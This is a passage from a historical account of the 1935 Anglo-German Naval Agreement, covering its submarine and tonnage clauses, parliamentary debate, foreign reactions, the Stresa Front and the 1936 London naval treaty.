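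The next sentence of the clause weakens the promise by allowing Germany to invite Britain to examine the new situation if "abnormal and exceptional construction" by other powers violently upset the balance of naval armaments. The notes do not define abnormal construction. George Hall told the Commons that the clause provided for a German increase in such a case, but it provided only for a discussion. In a separate paragraph, Hoare recorded that the ratio would stand unless the two governments agreed otherwise. Germany's right was thus weaker than that of the parties to the London treaty, whose escalator clause let them exceed their limits without each other's consent.

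Cocks noticed that if Britain and Germany could agree to raise the ratio, they could do so without asking France, even though French naval building might be the reason for the increase. On 27 June he asked whether Britain had the right to release Germany from the quota. Eyres Monsell answered that the terms were perfectly clear and that he could add nothing to them. Cocks called the agreement a "very slipshod document" (Hansard).

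In clause (d), Germany said it was prepared "in principle" to apply the 35 percent ratio to each type of ship. Captain King's argument for a balanced German fleet depended on a rule like this. A future general treaty could vary the percentages, as long as a gain in one type meant an equal loss in another. If no such treaty followed, or if it did not limit fleets by type, Britain and Germany would settle any variation between themselves, so Germany could not shift tonnage from battleships to cruisers on its own.

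Clause (e) made an exception that let Germany treat cruisers and destroyers as a single type for as long as other important naval powers did so. Germany could then give up destroyers to build more cruisers, or the reverse.

#### Submarines

The largest exception is in clause (f). Germany had the right to as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, but agreed not to exceed 45 percent of that tonnage in ordinary circumstances. If the German government faced a situation that "in their opinion" required more, it would notify Britain and hold a "friendly discussion" before exercising its right. The notes did not require the two governments to agree. Germany used the clause in December 1938.

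In July, John Wilmot, a Labour member, asked Eyres Monsell whether Germany would be the sole judge of these special circumstances. Eyres Monsell replied, "No, Sir," and explained that Germany could not exceed equality with Britain and had to give warning. Both points were correct, but they did not support his "No". Under the text, the German government would judge whether it needed more submarines, and Britain could only try to dissuade it.

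Submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's food supply in 1917. David Lloyd George, who had been prime minister then, told the Commons that he could not understand why the government had agreed to the clause before making another attempt to abolish submarines. Two newspapers had reported that the Germans offered to write support for abolition into the agreement. Eyres Monsell denied this on behalf of both delegations and read out the record of the talks, in which Germany said it would scrap its submarines if all countries agreed to abolish them. Churchill thought this a very safe offer because he saw no chance that France, Italy and Japan would agree.

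The one restraint in clause (f) was that extra submarines had to fit within the 35 percent total, so Germany would have to give up the same tonnage in other ships. This was a real sacrifice for a navy that wanted battleships, but it would matter much less to a navy planning to attack merchant shipping, the kind that worried King.

Germany's tonnage allowances would seldom divide exactly into ships of the largest permitted size, so clause (g) provided that the two governments would agree on small adjustments to let Germany use its full tonnage. These adjustments could not depart substantially or permanently from the overall ratio.

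### The tonnage that 35 percent allowed

The table applies the ratio to the tonnage that the Washington and London treaties allowed the Commonwealth at the end of 1936. On 26 June, Eyres Monsell gave the Commons the German figures for capital ships, destroyers and the whole fleet, and a combined figure of 118,650 tons for cruisers (Hansard). The other figures are calculated from the treaty limits.

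| Ship type | British Commonwealth, end of 1936 (tons) | Germany at 35 percent (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 474,750 | 166,163 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 146,800 | 51,380 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 192,200 | 67,270 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 18,445 |
| Total | 1,151,450 | 403,008 |

The total is about 3.7 times the 108,000 tons allowed under Part V.

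At 45 percent, Germany could have 23,715 tons of submarines but would have to take the extra 5,270 tons from its allowance for other types. At 100 percent, it could have 52,700 tons but would have to take 34,255 tons from other types, nearly the tonnage of the largest battleship the Washington treaty allowed. As Eyres Monsell pointed out, the agreement limited tonnage, not the number of boats. At 250 tons each, the size Germany had started with, 23,715 tons would allow 94 submarines.

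#### Two figures for battleships

Two days after the signing, the two sides were using different figures for capital ships. The *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi party newspaper, put Germany's entitlement at 183,750 tons of battleships, according to Papers Past's *German Fleet*. That is 35 percent of 525,000 tons, the original British limit under the Washington treaty. Eyres Monsell's 166,163 tons is 35 percent of 474,750, the tonnage left to Britain after the London treaty required it to scrap more ships. Neither figure was based on the ships actually afloat. Clause (a) referred only to tonnage "as defined by treaty", so each side could choose a treaty figure that suited it.

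The gap of about 17,600 tons mattered because France's limit of 175,000 tons lay between the two figures. Germany could have 8,750 tons more than France on the German calculation, but 8,837 tons less on the British one.

For other ships, the newspaper's figures were close to the British ones. It said Germany could add about 43,000 tons of destroyers to its existing twelve of 800 tons each. That makes 52,600 tons, compared with 52,500 in the table. It also expected two aircraft carriers of 20,000 tons and five cruisers of 10,000 tons, both within the limits.

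The choice of base also affected how many battleships Germany could build. Counting the three Panzerschiffe at their nominal 10,000 tons each, the British figure left 136,163 tons for new capital ships, enough for three battleships of 35,000 tons. A fourth would have exceeded the limit by 3,837 tons, which Germany might have asked for as an adjustment under clause (g). The German figure allowed four without any adjustment. On either figure, Germany could have built five ships of 26,000 tons, the size it announced for its first two.

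George Hall told the Commons that the agreement gave Germany more battleship tonnage than France. He was comparing percentages. Germany was allowed 35 percent of British tonnage, while France's limit was a third of Britain's original 525,000 tons. Hall was wrong on the actual tonnages given by the First Lord, Eyres Monsell. Cocks counted only France's modern battleships, including planned ones, which came to 154,000 tons, and argued that Germany's 166,000 tons would give it a superior battle fleet. Eyres Monsell preferred to compare whole fleets. He put Britain at 100, France at 50 and Germany at 35, and said France's lead over Germany of more than 40 percent was permanent.

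#### How British building raised the German limit

France would keep its lead only if it kept pace with Britain, because the German limit would rise whenever the British fleet grew. After the Washington and London treaties expired at the end of 1936, the German limit would depend on the Commonwealth's actual tonnage, unless a new treaty limited that tonnage. For every 100 tons that the Commonwealth then added to its fleet, Germany could add 35. A new British battleship of 35,000 tons would raise the German limit by 12,250 tons, unless Britain scrapped an old one.

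If Britain enlarged its whole fleet by a fifth and France did not, Germany's allowance on Eyres Monsell's scale would rise from 35 to 42 while France stayed at 50. France's lead over Germany would fall from 43 percent to 19 percent without Germany breaking any promise.

Ships that Britain built for reasons unrelated to Germany would still raise the German limit. The Admiralty wanted 70 cruisers to protect trade routes across the world, whereas the London treaty had allowed it 50. If the additional 20 were of average size, Germany could add the tonnage of seven cruisers and keep it all in the North Sea. Ships built against Japan would have the same effect. Britain's lead in tonnage would still grow, since Germany could add only 35 tons for every 100 that Britain added, but Britain had to spread its ships over several oceans.

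Eyres Monsell said the German limit would also fall in proportion if Britain reduced its submarine force. This mattered less in practice, because in 1935 hardly anyone expected the British fleet to shrink.

### What the notes left out

On 27 June Geoffrey Mander asked Hoare whether the agreement provided for mutual inspection of naval establishments. Hoare said it did not. David Mason asked whether the British had raised the subject, since Germany had previously been inclined to accept inspection, and Hoare told him to put down a separate question (Hansard).

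Like the notes of June 1935, the Washington and London treaties did not provide for inspectors, but they required each party to tell the others when it laid down a ship and how large the ship was. The notes imposed no such duty, although Germany published far less about its navy than Britain did. In the July debate Colonel John Gretton, a Conservative, warned that Germany could make submarine parts in scattered factories and assemble them before anyone noticed. He said Britain could not accurately check German building and would cause a diplomatic quarrel if it accused Germany of cheating.

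Germany had laid down two capital ships before the talks began. The agreement limited the German fleet by tonnage, but on 31 July Eyres Monsell admitted that when Britain signed, the Admiralty knew about the two ships but not their tonnage (Hansard).

The notes also set no maximum size for a single ship, and the Washington treaty's limits did not bind Germany. In clause (d) Germany said only that it favoured a system of maximum sizes. George Hall called the lack of a limit one of the most depressing features of the agreement, and recalled that the British government had proposed a worldwide cap of 22,000 tons and 11-inch guns in 1932. Shortly before the signing, Hector Bywater of the *Daily Telegraph* assumed in an estimate preserved in Papers Past that Germany would build five ships of about that size, but its first two were officially 26,000 tons.

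Eyres Monsell said that the delegations had discussed the size of ships but could settle it only at a conference with the other naval powers. This made some sense, because Britain would not want to bind itself and Germany to smaller battleships while Japan and the United States built larger ones. But the same reasoning applied to the ratio, which the government had agreed without waiting for a conference. Britain and Germany did not agree on a cap on the size of individual ships until 1937.

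The notes also did not specify how fast Germany could build. Under the London treaty, Britain could not start replacing its capital ships, which were on average 18 years old, until January 1937. Germany already had two under construction, giving it a head start of more than two years. Vice-Admiral Gordon Campbell, who generally supported the agreement, complained that it gave Germany a "brand new navy" while Britain went on spending millions to modernise old ships. He warned that a tonnage ratio of 35 to 100 could therefore overstate Britain's advantage in battle.

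Finally, the agreement had no exit clause. Cocks asked on 31 July how much notice Britain would have to give to end it. Hoare answered that the notes made no provision for denunciation and that ending the agreement would require mutual consent. When Cocks asked whether that meant Britain could never get out, he was told of no other way.

Britain thought one benefit of the agreement was its permanence. Eyres Monsell had told the Commons that the offer might avert naval rivalry with Germany "for all time". But the notes had no equivalent of the two years' notice in the Washington treaty, so Britain could not count on a warning if Germany decided to leave. When Germany denounced the agreement in April 1939, Britain replied that it was expressly permanent and that the notes laid down how the parties could modify it, as the memorandum on WW2DB shows. Britain had the better legal argument but could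 not hold Germany to the ratio.

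## Reactions to the agreement, and whether it broke the Stresa Front, 1935–1936

Britain gave the other naval powers eleven days' warning. On 7 June the Foreign Office handed the French, Italian and Japanese embassies a secret aide-mémoire, or diplomatic summary, that described the German offer and asked for comments within a few days. The American embassy received one too. The government said it thought it right to accept the offer but had not yet replied formally. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, understood that Britain had already accepted informally, whatever the continental naval powers might think, and was delaying the formal reply "as a matter of tactics".

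The aide-mémoire covered the permanence of the ratio and its application to each type of ship. It did not mention submarines, or Germany's right to ask for a review if other powers built abnormally. The negotiators may not have settled those points yet, but the omissions meant that France, Italy and Japan were commenting on an outline without two of its most contentious clauses. Bingham added that the British had thought it expedient not to raise the ships Germany already had in breach of Versailles, though they expected that the French and Italians might do so.

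### France's objection

The French government gave its reply to the British ambassador in Paris on 17 June and left an identical note at the Foreign Office on 18 June, the day Hoare and Ribbentrop signed the agreement. In the Commons on 10 July, Cocks asked why ministers had not taken a little time to consider the French reply. Anthony Eden, then Minister for League of Nations Affairs, answered only that Britain had sent France the outline. He also said during that sitting that the German delegation had set no time limit for signing, according to Hansard (1935).

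Eden's second answer weakens the government's case for haste. Ribbentrop's ultimatum of 4 June concerned the ratio, which the Cabinet conceded a day later. Britain could have spent a week on the French note without missing any deadline Germany had set.

In the note, France denied that Britain could accept a German percentage contrary to the peace treaty, and declared itself free of the naval ratios. On 25 June, the naval committee of the Chamber of Deputies unanimously passed a resolution, which George Hall later read to the Commons. The committee argued that the agreement annulled the naval clauses of Versailles, and that France had accepted the Washington treaty only because of those clauses. It concluded that France had recovered "complete liberty in naval matters" until the powers made new agreements, and asked the government to keep enough ships for both the Mediterranean and the Atlantic.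 According to Papers Past, François Piétri, the navy minister, said that the French fleet, counting ships under construction, already stood at 54 percent of the British.

The committee's argument was hard to reconcile with the government's. If Britain had no authority to change the peace treaty, its agreement with Germany could not have annulled any of it. The freedom France claimed also made little legal difference, because Japan's notice already meant that the Washington treaty would end on 31 December 1936, about eighteen months later.

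French complaints about geography were more substantial. The New Republic pointed out that France had two coasts to defend and Germany one, and that Germany had a larger merchant fleet to draw on and a stronger shipbuilding industry. The British government sent Eden to Paris to calm the French, and the Star (Christchurch)'s *Successful Visit* (1935) suggests he had some success. It reported that the French recognised that Britain had acted because it feared another veto like Barthou's rejection of the German offer in April 1934, but that they were still unhappy about German superiority in the North Sea and the speed of German building.

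### Italy, Japan, the United States and the Baltic

Italy's reply was much milder, reserving its government's opinion but expressing willingness to enter discussions, according to Papers Past. Italy had less to fear from a German fleet than France did, and might even gain from one. Cocks argued that the French and British fleets would have to concentrate in the North Sea, leaving Italy dominant in the Mediterranean and Japan in the Far East. Japan did not object, provided that the agreement did not affect its own position and proposals (*The Times*, in Papers Past).

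Bingham, the American ambassador in London, called the agreement a constructive contribution. He suggested that Washington send the Foreign Office a few words of general approval, which he had reason to believe would be welcome.

The Soviet Union was hostile to the agreement. Hall told the Commons that Moscow had denounced it, and he said it gave Germany complete command of the Baltic. Britain tried to reassure the Soviet government, though its assurances did not alter the balance of ships there. In June the British ambassador told Foreign Minister Maxim Litvinov that Britain would certainly invite the Soviet Union to a general naval conference, according to Bullitt, the American ambassador in Moscow. On 25 July Geoffrey Mander asked Eden to confirm that the agreement did not depart from the joint communiqué on collective security that Eden had helped to issue in Moscow in March. Eden answered,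 "Yes, Sir" (Hansard (1935)).

The smaller northern countries had no such assurances. Cocks read the Commons long extracts from a 6 July article by the Scandinavian correspondent of *The Times*. The correspondent wrote that Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark had enjoyed seventeen years of "effortless security", which German rearmament had ended. Swedes thought Germany would be stronger in the Baltic than before 1914, when the Russian fleet had roughly balanced the German one. Danes would have to reconsider national defence, and supporters of rearmament had gained ground in Finland and Sweden.

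Most of this alarm was about German ships, which Germany had begun to build without asking Britain, but some was about Britain's decision to sign the agreement. A Swedish Liberal newspaper concluded that Britain had let the Baltic and the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, leave its sphere of interest, and that Sweden now had only France to turn to.

### Was the agreement legal?

British opinion was divided too. Aubrey Williams wrote in *Britain and Germany* that the government and its press rejoiced, while many independent Britons thought the haste somewhat indecent and the country a little dishonoured. The legal argument had already begun when the Commons debated the agreement, first on 11 July within a wider discussion of foreign policy, then at greater length on 22 July.

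On 1 July Cocks asked what standing the agreement had while Part V of the Versailles treaty remained in force. Hoare answered that it bound Britain and Germany and "in no way affects the rights" of any other country, whether under Part V or otherwise (Hansard, 1935). Britain also kept its rights under Part V on everything the agreement did not cover. The government would register the agreement with the League of Nations.

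Hoare treated the agreement as a waiver, in which Britain gave up its own claim to hold Germany to the naval clauses but France and Italy could still press theirs. Cocks disagreed. He told the House on 22 July that the agreement was illegal because it contradicted a treaty that was still law, and that an international tribunal would be bound to say so. He cited the League Council's April resolution, under which a change to a treaty needed the consent of the other contracting parties, and drew attention to the plural "parties".

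Hoare had an answer to the narrow charge, since a state can usually waive its own rights without asking anyone. But Britain had also recognised a permanent German fleet of a stated size and accepted that any future general treaty must let Germany keep the ratio. France still had the legal right to enforce the old limits, but Britain, whose navy was most able to uphold that right, could hardly have helped.

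Sir Herbert Samuel, the Liberal leader, thought the critics were being pedantic. He argued on 11 July that the disarmament clauses were dead, and that refusing Hitler's offer because of them meant saying that "whatever is illegal must therefore be unlimited" (Hansard (1935)). But he had reservations about the form of the agreement. He would have preferred a provisional one that took effect on signature but was not ratified until the powers had reached a general settlement of the disarmament clauses. This would have given Germany its ratio while still leaving Britain and its partners something to withhold.

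### France's 43 percent lead

Hoare's main practical argument on 11 July was that the agreement benefited France. He took the French fleet at its existing level, about half the size of the British. If the British fleet is counted as 100, France had 50 and Germany was allowed 35, a French lead of 43 percent over Germany. Hoare said the French fleet had been about 30 percent weaker than the German before the First World War.

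France's lead over Germany depended heavily on which ships were counted. In June, Robert Craigie had told the American embassy that the agreement would give France an estimated lead of 30 percent, in talks that dealt only with ships still under the treaty age limits. That implies a French fleet of 45 or 46 on the same scale. Piétri's figure of 54, which included unfinished ships, gives France a lead of 54 percent. In July, ministers were using a more reassuring figure than Craigie, their own negotiator, had used in June.

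The critics replied that tonnage was a poor measure of fighting strength when one fleet was old and the other new. Cocks compared modern battleships alone and found Germany ahead. Churchill accepted that the First Lord's percentages looked satisfactory for France, but argued that if Germany completed its quota within a few years, all but the latest French ships would then need rebuilding, and the new German ships would be "overwhelmingly superior" in quality. He calculated that four annual programmes the size of the first would bring Germany close to 35 percent of the existing British fleet by 1939 or 1940, some years before the Admiralty expected.

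Hoare's comparison with 1914 left out Britain. Cocks said that before the war France had been able to move its ships to the Mediterranean because the Royal Navy guarded France's northern coast. Eyres Monsell replied by asking whether Locarno meant nothing to the French. Britain had promised in that 1925 treaty to help France against a German attack, so the two fleets together would have 150 to Germany's 35. He called this a superiority of more than 400 percent, though 150 is about 329 percent more than 35. His argument was strong in theory, but it required France to rely on a British promise a few weeks after Britain had made its own arrangement with Germany, and to assume that the British fleet would not be needed elsewhere.

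### Two pieces of a jigsaw

On 20 June Stanley Baldwin told the Commons that the main purpose of the talks had been to prepare the way for a general naval conference (Papers Past's *Preparing a Way*). On 22 July Eyres Monsell compared naval negotiation to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces kept changing shape, size and colour. He said that if Britain could fit two important pieces together, it would have made a start on the whole.

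He also quoted the president of the French Senate's foreign affairs committee, who saw nothing in the February declaration to stop Britain from making a preliminary agreement with Germany. The senator wondered whether France had irritated its friends by insisting on linking every question to every other. He said those methods had ended in Germany rearming on land to 130 percent of the French army. Eyres Monsell added that Germany would have accepted an army of 300,000 men in January 1934 and now had 550,000.

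This was the best part of the government's case, and it persuaded Samuel, who compared the French approach to the old Polish parliament, where any member could block a law. But the senator had defended a preliminary agreement, and Britain had signed a permanent one. Churchill interrupted Eyres Monsell to make him confirm that it was permanent. Britain had fixed Germany's share indefinitely, while hoping to settle the other powers' fleets only until 1942.

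Churchill saw another difficulty with the agreement. It tied the German limit to the size of the British fleet, which still depended on what Japan, the United States, France and Italy decided. Neither fleet's size was fixed, and the other powers now had to allow for both. Hall made a similar complaint by quoting the American magazine *The Nation*, which argued that naval questions, like tariffs, never concern just two countries.

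### What else could Britain have done?

Vice-Admiral Taylor, a Conservative, said Germany had built an army and an air force and meant to build a navy, and he asked the critics what they would have done to stop it. He thought only war would have worked. League sanctions would break down because no country would apply them, he argued, and collective security was excellent in theory but impossible in practice. Eyres Monsell asked the same question and named force and a large, wasteful expansion of the British fleet as the two alternatives to the agreement.

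Nobody proposed force. George Lansbury, the pacifist Labour leader, said that he was not asking for war. Lloyd George insisted that he had answered the question elsewhere. It had come up on 11 July, after he called Stresa a "fatuous piece of bluster" and pointed to the economic sanctions that the League Council had discussed in April. Sir Austen Chamberlain, a former foreign secretary, told him that sanctions would work only with a blockade, and that a blockade was an act of war. Lloyd George disagreed, but when Chamberlain pressed him on what he would have done instead, he said only that he would never have let things reach that stage.

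Taylor was probably right that only force would have stopped German naval building in 1935. But most critics were asking whether Britain had to endorse it, and do so alone.

Cocks wanted the powers to declare any German ships beyond the Versailles limits illegal unless every power approved them. If Germany went ahead, he wanted the others to organise themselves so that they would hopelessly outnumber even its enlarged fleet. The ships for this largely existed, as Eyres Monsell's own figure of 150 to 35 showed. But the plan required France and Britain to trust each other in a crisis, and it required money. Cocks said he had always been ready to pay for an efficient navy that upheld the League, but Hall, opening for the same party, spent much of his speech deploring the cost of armaments. Labour could not easily oppose both the agreement's limit on Germany and the spending needed in its place.

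The most widely supported alternative was a naval conference. Hall asked why the government had not used Hitler's offer as the occasion to call one. Lansbury would have waited a week or two for the League committee set up after Stresa to report, and then sought a standstill in building while the powers met. Hitler might have withdrawn the offer, however. Japan's rejection of the ratios underlying the old treaties was another obstacle, and even Hall doubted that a conference would meet.

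Lloyd George made a narrower proposal, to try again to abolish submarines. He said France had refused when Germany had none, because it then had nothing to gain by giving up its own. Now Germany was building submarines that might cut France off from its colonies. Taylor replied that Britain had wanted to abolish submarines since they first appeared and that France had always refused. Lloyd George had found a real change in French interests, but Churchill was surely right that Italy and Japan would have refused as well, so another attempt would have risked little but probably achieved nothing.

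Churchill and Samuel came closest to a workable alternative. Without rejecting the German offer, Churchill would have told Germany that it involved a breach of the treaty, noted the facts, and referred the matter to the countries that had just joined Britain in condemning such breaches. He admitted that this might have left Britain without complete assurance about the ratio, but did not believe Britain would have been worse off. Even if Germany could complete its quota by 1939, as he feared, Britain had time to find out.

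Labour moved to cut the Admiralty's funds by £100, the usual way of registering a protest, and the House rejected the motion by 247 votes to 44. The vote is a poor measure of support for the agreement. Hansard's division list shows Churchill in the majority, along with Colonel Gretton, who had called Britain's position deplorable and accused the government of going behind its partners' backs. Both men wanted a larger navy and were unlikely to vote to reduce its funds.

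### Did it break the Stresa Front?

By 11 July Churchill thought that the Stresa Front had been "shaken if not, indeed, dissolved". He said that in the previous six weeks Britain had done damage by condoning treaty breaking, weakening the League and making a side deal for its own advantage. His criticisms were fair, but the front also had other problems, several of which predated the agreement.

The Stresa Front had been weak from the start. The three governments had promised no particular action, and Germany tested them eleven days after the declaration by disclosing its submarines. "Where was the action?" Lloyd George asked. The only action had been Britain's decision to continue the naval talks. Chamberlain made only a modest case for the declaration, arguing that silence would have been worse.

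France had also made its own arrangement, signing a pact of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union on 2 May 1935, between Stresa and the naval agreement. Hoare alluded to such deals when he told "friendly critics abroad" that Britain had applauded when they made independent arrangements for their own security. The comparison is imperfect because the naval agreement set aside limits on Germany that France regarded as part of its own protection, while the Franco-Soviet pact did not release Germany from a treaty that Britain had signed. Still, the pact shows that members of the front did not expect to clear every agreement with each other.

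The dispute over Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, did far more harm to the Stresa Front than the naval agreement did. Italian and Abyssinian troops had clashed at Walwal in December 1934, and Italy spent the first half of 1935 sending soldiers to East Africa. At Stresa the three powers avoided the subject by confining their declaration to the peace of Europe. In late June Eden proposed in Rome that Britain give Abyssinia a strip of British Somaliland, including the port of Zeila, if Abyssinia made concessions to Italy. Mussolini rejected the offer. Italy invaded on 3 October, and the League's economic sanctions, which Britain and France both supported, took effect on 18 November. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936, Italy was still under those sanctions and had little reason to help the governments imposing them.

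Britain would have faced this conflict without any naval agreement. Because Abyssinia belonged to the League, Britain could either support the League and lose Italy's cooperation or placate Italy and discredit the League. Chamberlain explained on 11 July that placating Italy was no safer, because if the League's promises were worth nothing to Abyssinia, they would be worth nothing to Austria, whose independence was the Stresa powers' main concern in Europe.

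The agreement may have made the conflict harder to handle. Churchill argued that if Britain rebuked Italy too strongly, it would now invite the reply that it ignored treaty breaking when its own interests were at stake. Lloyd George added that the League could not have one rule for Germany and another for Italy. These were good debating points that Mussolini could use. But his troops were already moving before June, so the agreement was not the reason he went to war. At most, it led him to expect milder consequences.

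Historians have disagreed about the agreement partly because they have asked different questions about it. D. C. Watt called his 1956 article an "interim judgement", and Hoerber notes that the relevant Cabinet papers opened only in the late 1960s. Charles Bloch, in a 1966 article, treated the deal as a deliberate British betrayal of France. According to a bibliography by Exeter University's Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, Eva Haraszti argued in a 1974 book that the agreement paved the way for appeasement, though the bibliography considers her treatment superficial. Hoerber, who looks mainly at motives, finds the agreement consistent with Britain's general policy of limiting navies by treaty. Best, who deals more with effects, records that critics have often blamed the agreement for damaging the common front, and concludes that it embittered relations with France when unity was essential.

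Hoerber and Best can both be right, since a policy may be sincere and still offend an ally. The dates do not support the stronger claim that the agreement alone destroyed the Stresa Front.

#### The damage to trust

France had reasons for distrust that predated the June agreement. On 16 March, the day he announced conscription, Hitler told the British ambassador roughly what fleet he wanted. The Foreign Office passed this to the American embassy three days later and asked it to keep the matter strictly confidential, because it understood that Hitler had not mentioned naval strengths to the French. Atherton, the American chargé d'affaires, also reported that Simon meant to explain to Hitler that ratios were futile, but Britain accepted one within three months.

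This gives some support to Bloch's suspicion, but not to the idea that Britain planned to deceive France throughout. Hitler's figure was public from 21 May, and France had the outline from 7 June. Britain did inform the French, though late and incompletely, but gave them no part in the decision.

The agreement also gave away something that Britain and France had meant to bargain with under the February declaration. Cocks argued that by conceding the naval part of that bargain first, Britain had weakened its partners' leverage over the rest. On 11 July Hoare publicly urged Hitler to take "the next necessary step" and help conclude pacts for Eastern and Central Europe, but he now had one less thing to offer in return. Samuel complained the same day that negotiations for the air pact, which ministers had hoped the naval agreement would bring closer, had not begun. Hoare blamed this partly on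 governments, including the French, that wanted to settle everything together. The naval agreement of 18 June had given them more reason to insist on that.

#### The damage to naval limits

The agreement's effect on naval limits is easier to exaggerate, because French ministers had claimed freedom from the ratios six months earlier. In December 1934 Pierre Laval, the foreign minister, and Piétri told committees of the Chamber that Japan's denunciation of the Washington treaty would leave France free to build as it chose, according to Straus, the American ambassador in Paris. The naval committee's resolution of June 1935 gave France a second argument for a freedom it already expected to have.

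The rivalry between France and Italy also predated the agreement. In the summer of 1934 Piétri told the American chargé, Marriner, that Italy had authorised battleships of 35,000 tons, while France had not and saw no need for ships of that size. If all went well, he said, France might be more flexible about limits on each type of ship. A year later his colleagues in the Chamber wanted a fleet strong enough for two seas. The German quota, Italy's battleships and Japan's withdrawal all helped to harden the French position.

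Much warship building was due even without the agreement. Hall told the Commons that some 720 warships of the five treaty powers would pass their age limits between 1936 and 1942. He was arguing for renewing the old treaties, but his figure also makes it hard to see the agreement as the only cause of the "outburst of shipbuilding" that Churchill predicted on 11 July. Churchill himself attributed the outburst to the return of German naval power, which he said would have happened anyway.

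When the powers met in London that December, the *Berliner Tageblatt* said the talks would be far more complicated than in 1930. According to a summary sent home by Dodd, the American ambassador in Berlin, the newspaper cited British naval movements in the Mediterranean, an agreement between France and Italy that had weakened Britain's position, and Japan's insistence on parity. A newspaper in Nazi Germany was not free to blame Hitler's agreement with Britain, but Japan's demand for parity, at least, had nothing to do with the German fleet.

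## The 1936 London treaty and Britain's further bilateral treaties, 1936–1938

In the Foreign Office's text of their June 1935 notes, Britain and Germany both predicted that their agreement would "facilitate the conclusion of a general agreement" among all the naval powers. The London naval conference, which opened on 9 December 1935, was the first test of that prediction. When the delegates signed a treaty on 25 March 1936, Japan had already walked out, Italy declined to sign, and Germany had not taken part in the conference.

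### Japan's departure and the end of ratios

In London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", a single ceiling on total tonnage for every power. Earl Stanhope, one of the British signatories, later told the Lords that the other delegations refused because Japan had less to defend than several of them (Hansard, 1937). A Japanese fleet as large as Britain's, kept in the western Pacific, would have outnumbered anything Britain could send there.

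The Japanese delegates wanted to discuss other matters before parity, but the British refused, according to summaries of American cables in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. Japan withdrew from the conference on 15 January 1936. Its statement, excerpted on ibiblio, said it had become clear that the principles of its proposal "cannot secure general support". Japan also said it did not intend to start a naval race. The Anglo-German agreement had no bearing on this dispute, so it could not have removed the largest obstacle to a general treaty.

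Britain had already dropped ratios in favour of declared building plans. These were politically easier to accept, because a government could declare its plans without signing a statement of its own inferiority. Many Japanese officers felt their government had signed such a statement in 1922.

After Japan left, the remaining powers could not agree on any totals. President Roosevelt still hoped to stay within the existing tonnage limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them. But in early February the British explained to the American delegation why they could not promise a final figure for cruisers and destroyers. In the end the powers agreed only to declare their building one year at a time. Stanhope later praised the new treaty for not limiting Britain to fifty cruisers, as the 1930 treaty had, and said no naval officer he had met thought fifty enough.

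Two bilateral understandings about the relative size of fleets survived. Anthony Eden, foreign secretary since December, exchanged notes with Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, on keeping the British and American navies equal. Germany remained bound to 35 percent, measured from 1937 against the Commonwealth's actual tonnage.

### The dispute over inviting Germany

Eden told the French that Britain needed a naval agreement and that Germany had to take part in it. The French delegates objected. The Northern Advocate's *Invitation to Germany* (1936) reported from London that France had virtually threatened to leave the conference over the question. According to the report, France would in principle have liked Germany to attend, but believed that Germany's presence, given its agreement with Britain, would amount to a breach of Versailles that no French government could condone.

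This is only one newspaper's account, but the American cables confirm that France resisted and show what it wanted in return. On 12 February the French wanted an understanding with Britain about a possible German violation of the Rhineland before they would accept German participation. By 17 February the French navy minister was prepared to accept German participation if talks on air and land forces followed. A day later a French delegate offered to initial a treaty that would take effect only once "general political questions" were solved. Davis refused to make an American signature depend on a European settlement, and the British agreed with him.

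On 25 February the British told Davis of a French proposal to separate the two problems. Four powers would sign a treaty, and Britain would later make a supplementary one with Germany. The American government did not object but said it would take no part in any bilateral agreement with Germany. German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March, and the delegates finished their treaty without Germany.

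The Anglo-German agreement made the general negotiation harder by giving France a legal reason to exclude Germany from it. France might well have objected to Germany's participation anyway, since the German fleet already exceeded the Versailles limits. But the agreement also gave Britain a working relationship with Germany on naval matters. France had complained about this separate deal in 1935, but its proposal that Britain make another one relied on that relationship.

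### Italy's refusal

Italy's reasons for not signing were mostly political. On 26 February Dino Grandi, the Italian ambassador in London, told Davis that Italy could not sign while it was at war in Abyssinia and under sanctions. The Italian navy also disliked a proposed ban on building ships between 10,000 and 20,000 tons, especially while war with Britain seemed possible. But Grandi said Mussolini could give way on technical points if the political difficulty disappeared.

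Two days later the Italian ambassador in Washington gave Hull, the American secretary of state, a further reason. Italy was dissatisfied with Britain's reply to its complaint about arrangements for Britain, France, Yugoslavia, Turkey and Greece to help each other against Italy. Italy still had not signed by October, three months after the League lifted its sanctions. The British ambassador in Rome believed the real obstacle was Italy's wish for a more definite programme of European cooperation.

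Grandi had suggested leaving the treaty open for Italy to join later, and the delegates did so. Article 31 allowed any signatory of the 1930 London treaty to join. This included Italy and Japan but excluded Germany and the Soviet Union, so Britain could bring those two under the same rules only through separate treaties.

### Limits on ships, but not on fleets

The United States, France and the signatory British Commonwealth governments agreed to qualitative limits until the end of 1942. The table lists the main limits, taken from NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

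| Ship type | Largest size (tons) | Largest gun (inches) | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 14, or 16 if any Washington power did not accept 14 | No main guns under 10 inches before 1943 |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 | 6.1 | No more than ten guns above 5.25 inches |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 8,000 | 6.1 | No new ships outside these limits before 1943 |
| Submarines | 2,000 | 5.1 | None |

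The treaty also barred capital ships of less than 17,500 tons until 1943, apart from a class of small, heavily gunned ships of up to 8,000 tons. Together with the limit on cruisers, this meant that the parties could build no surface warships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons except aircraft carriers and auxiliaries. The Panzerschiff fell within that range. Stanhope told the Lords that there would be no more ships of the "pocket battleship type", which upset every other country's building programme. Admiral Chatfield had wanted such a rule for years.

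Britain and the United States had another reason to want it. Both had many 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Churchill pointed out in the Commons that a 15,000-ton ship with 9- or 10-inch guns would make them all obsolete.

#### Advance notice

The 1936 treaty required each party to report a ship before laying its keel, rather than afterwards as in the earlier treaties. In the first four months of each year, every government told the others how many ships of each type it planned and the calibre of their largest guns. Then, at least four months before laying down a ship, it reported the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft. If it changed the design significantly before laying the keel, the four months began again.

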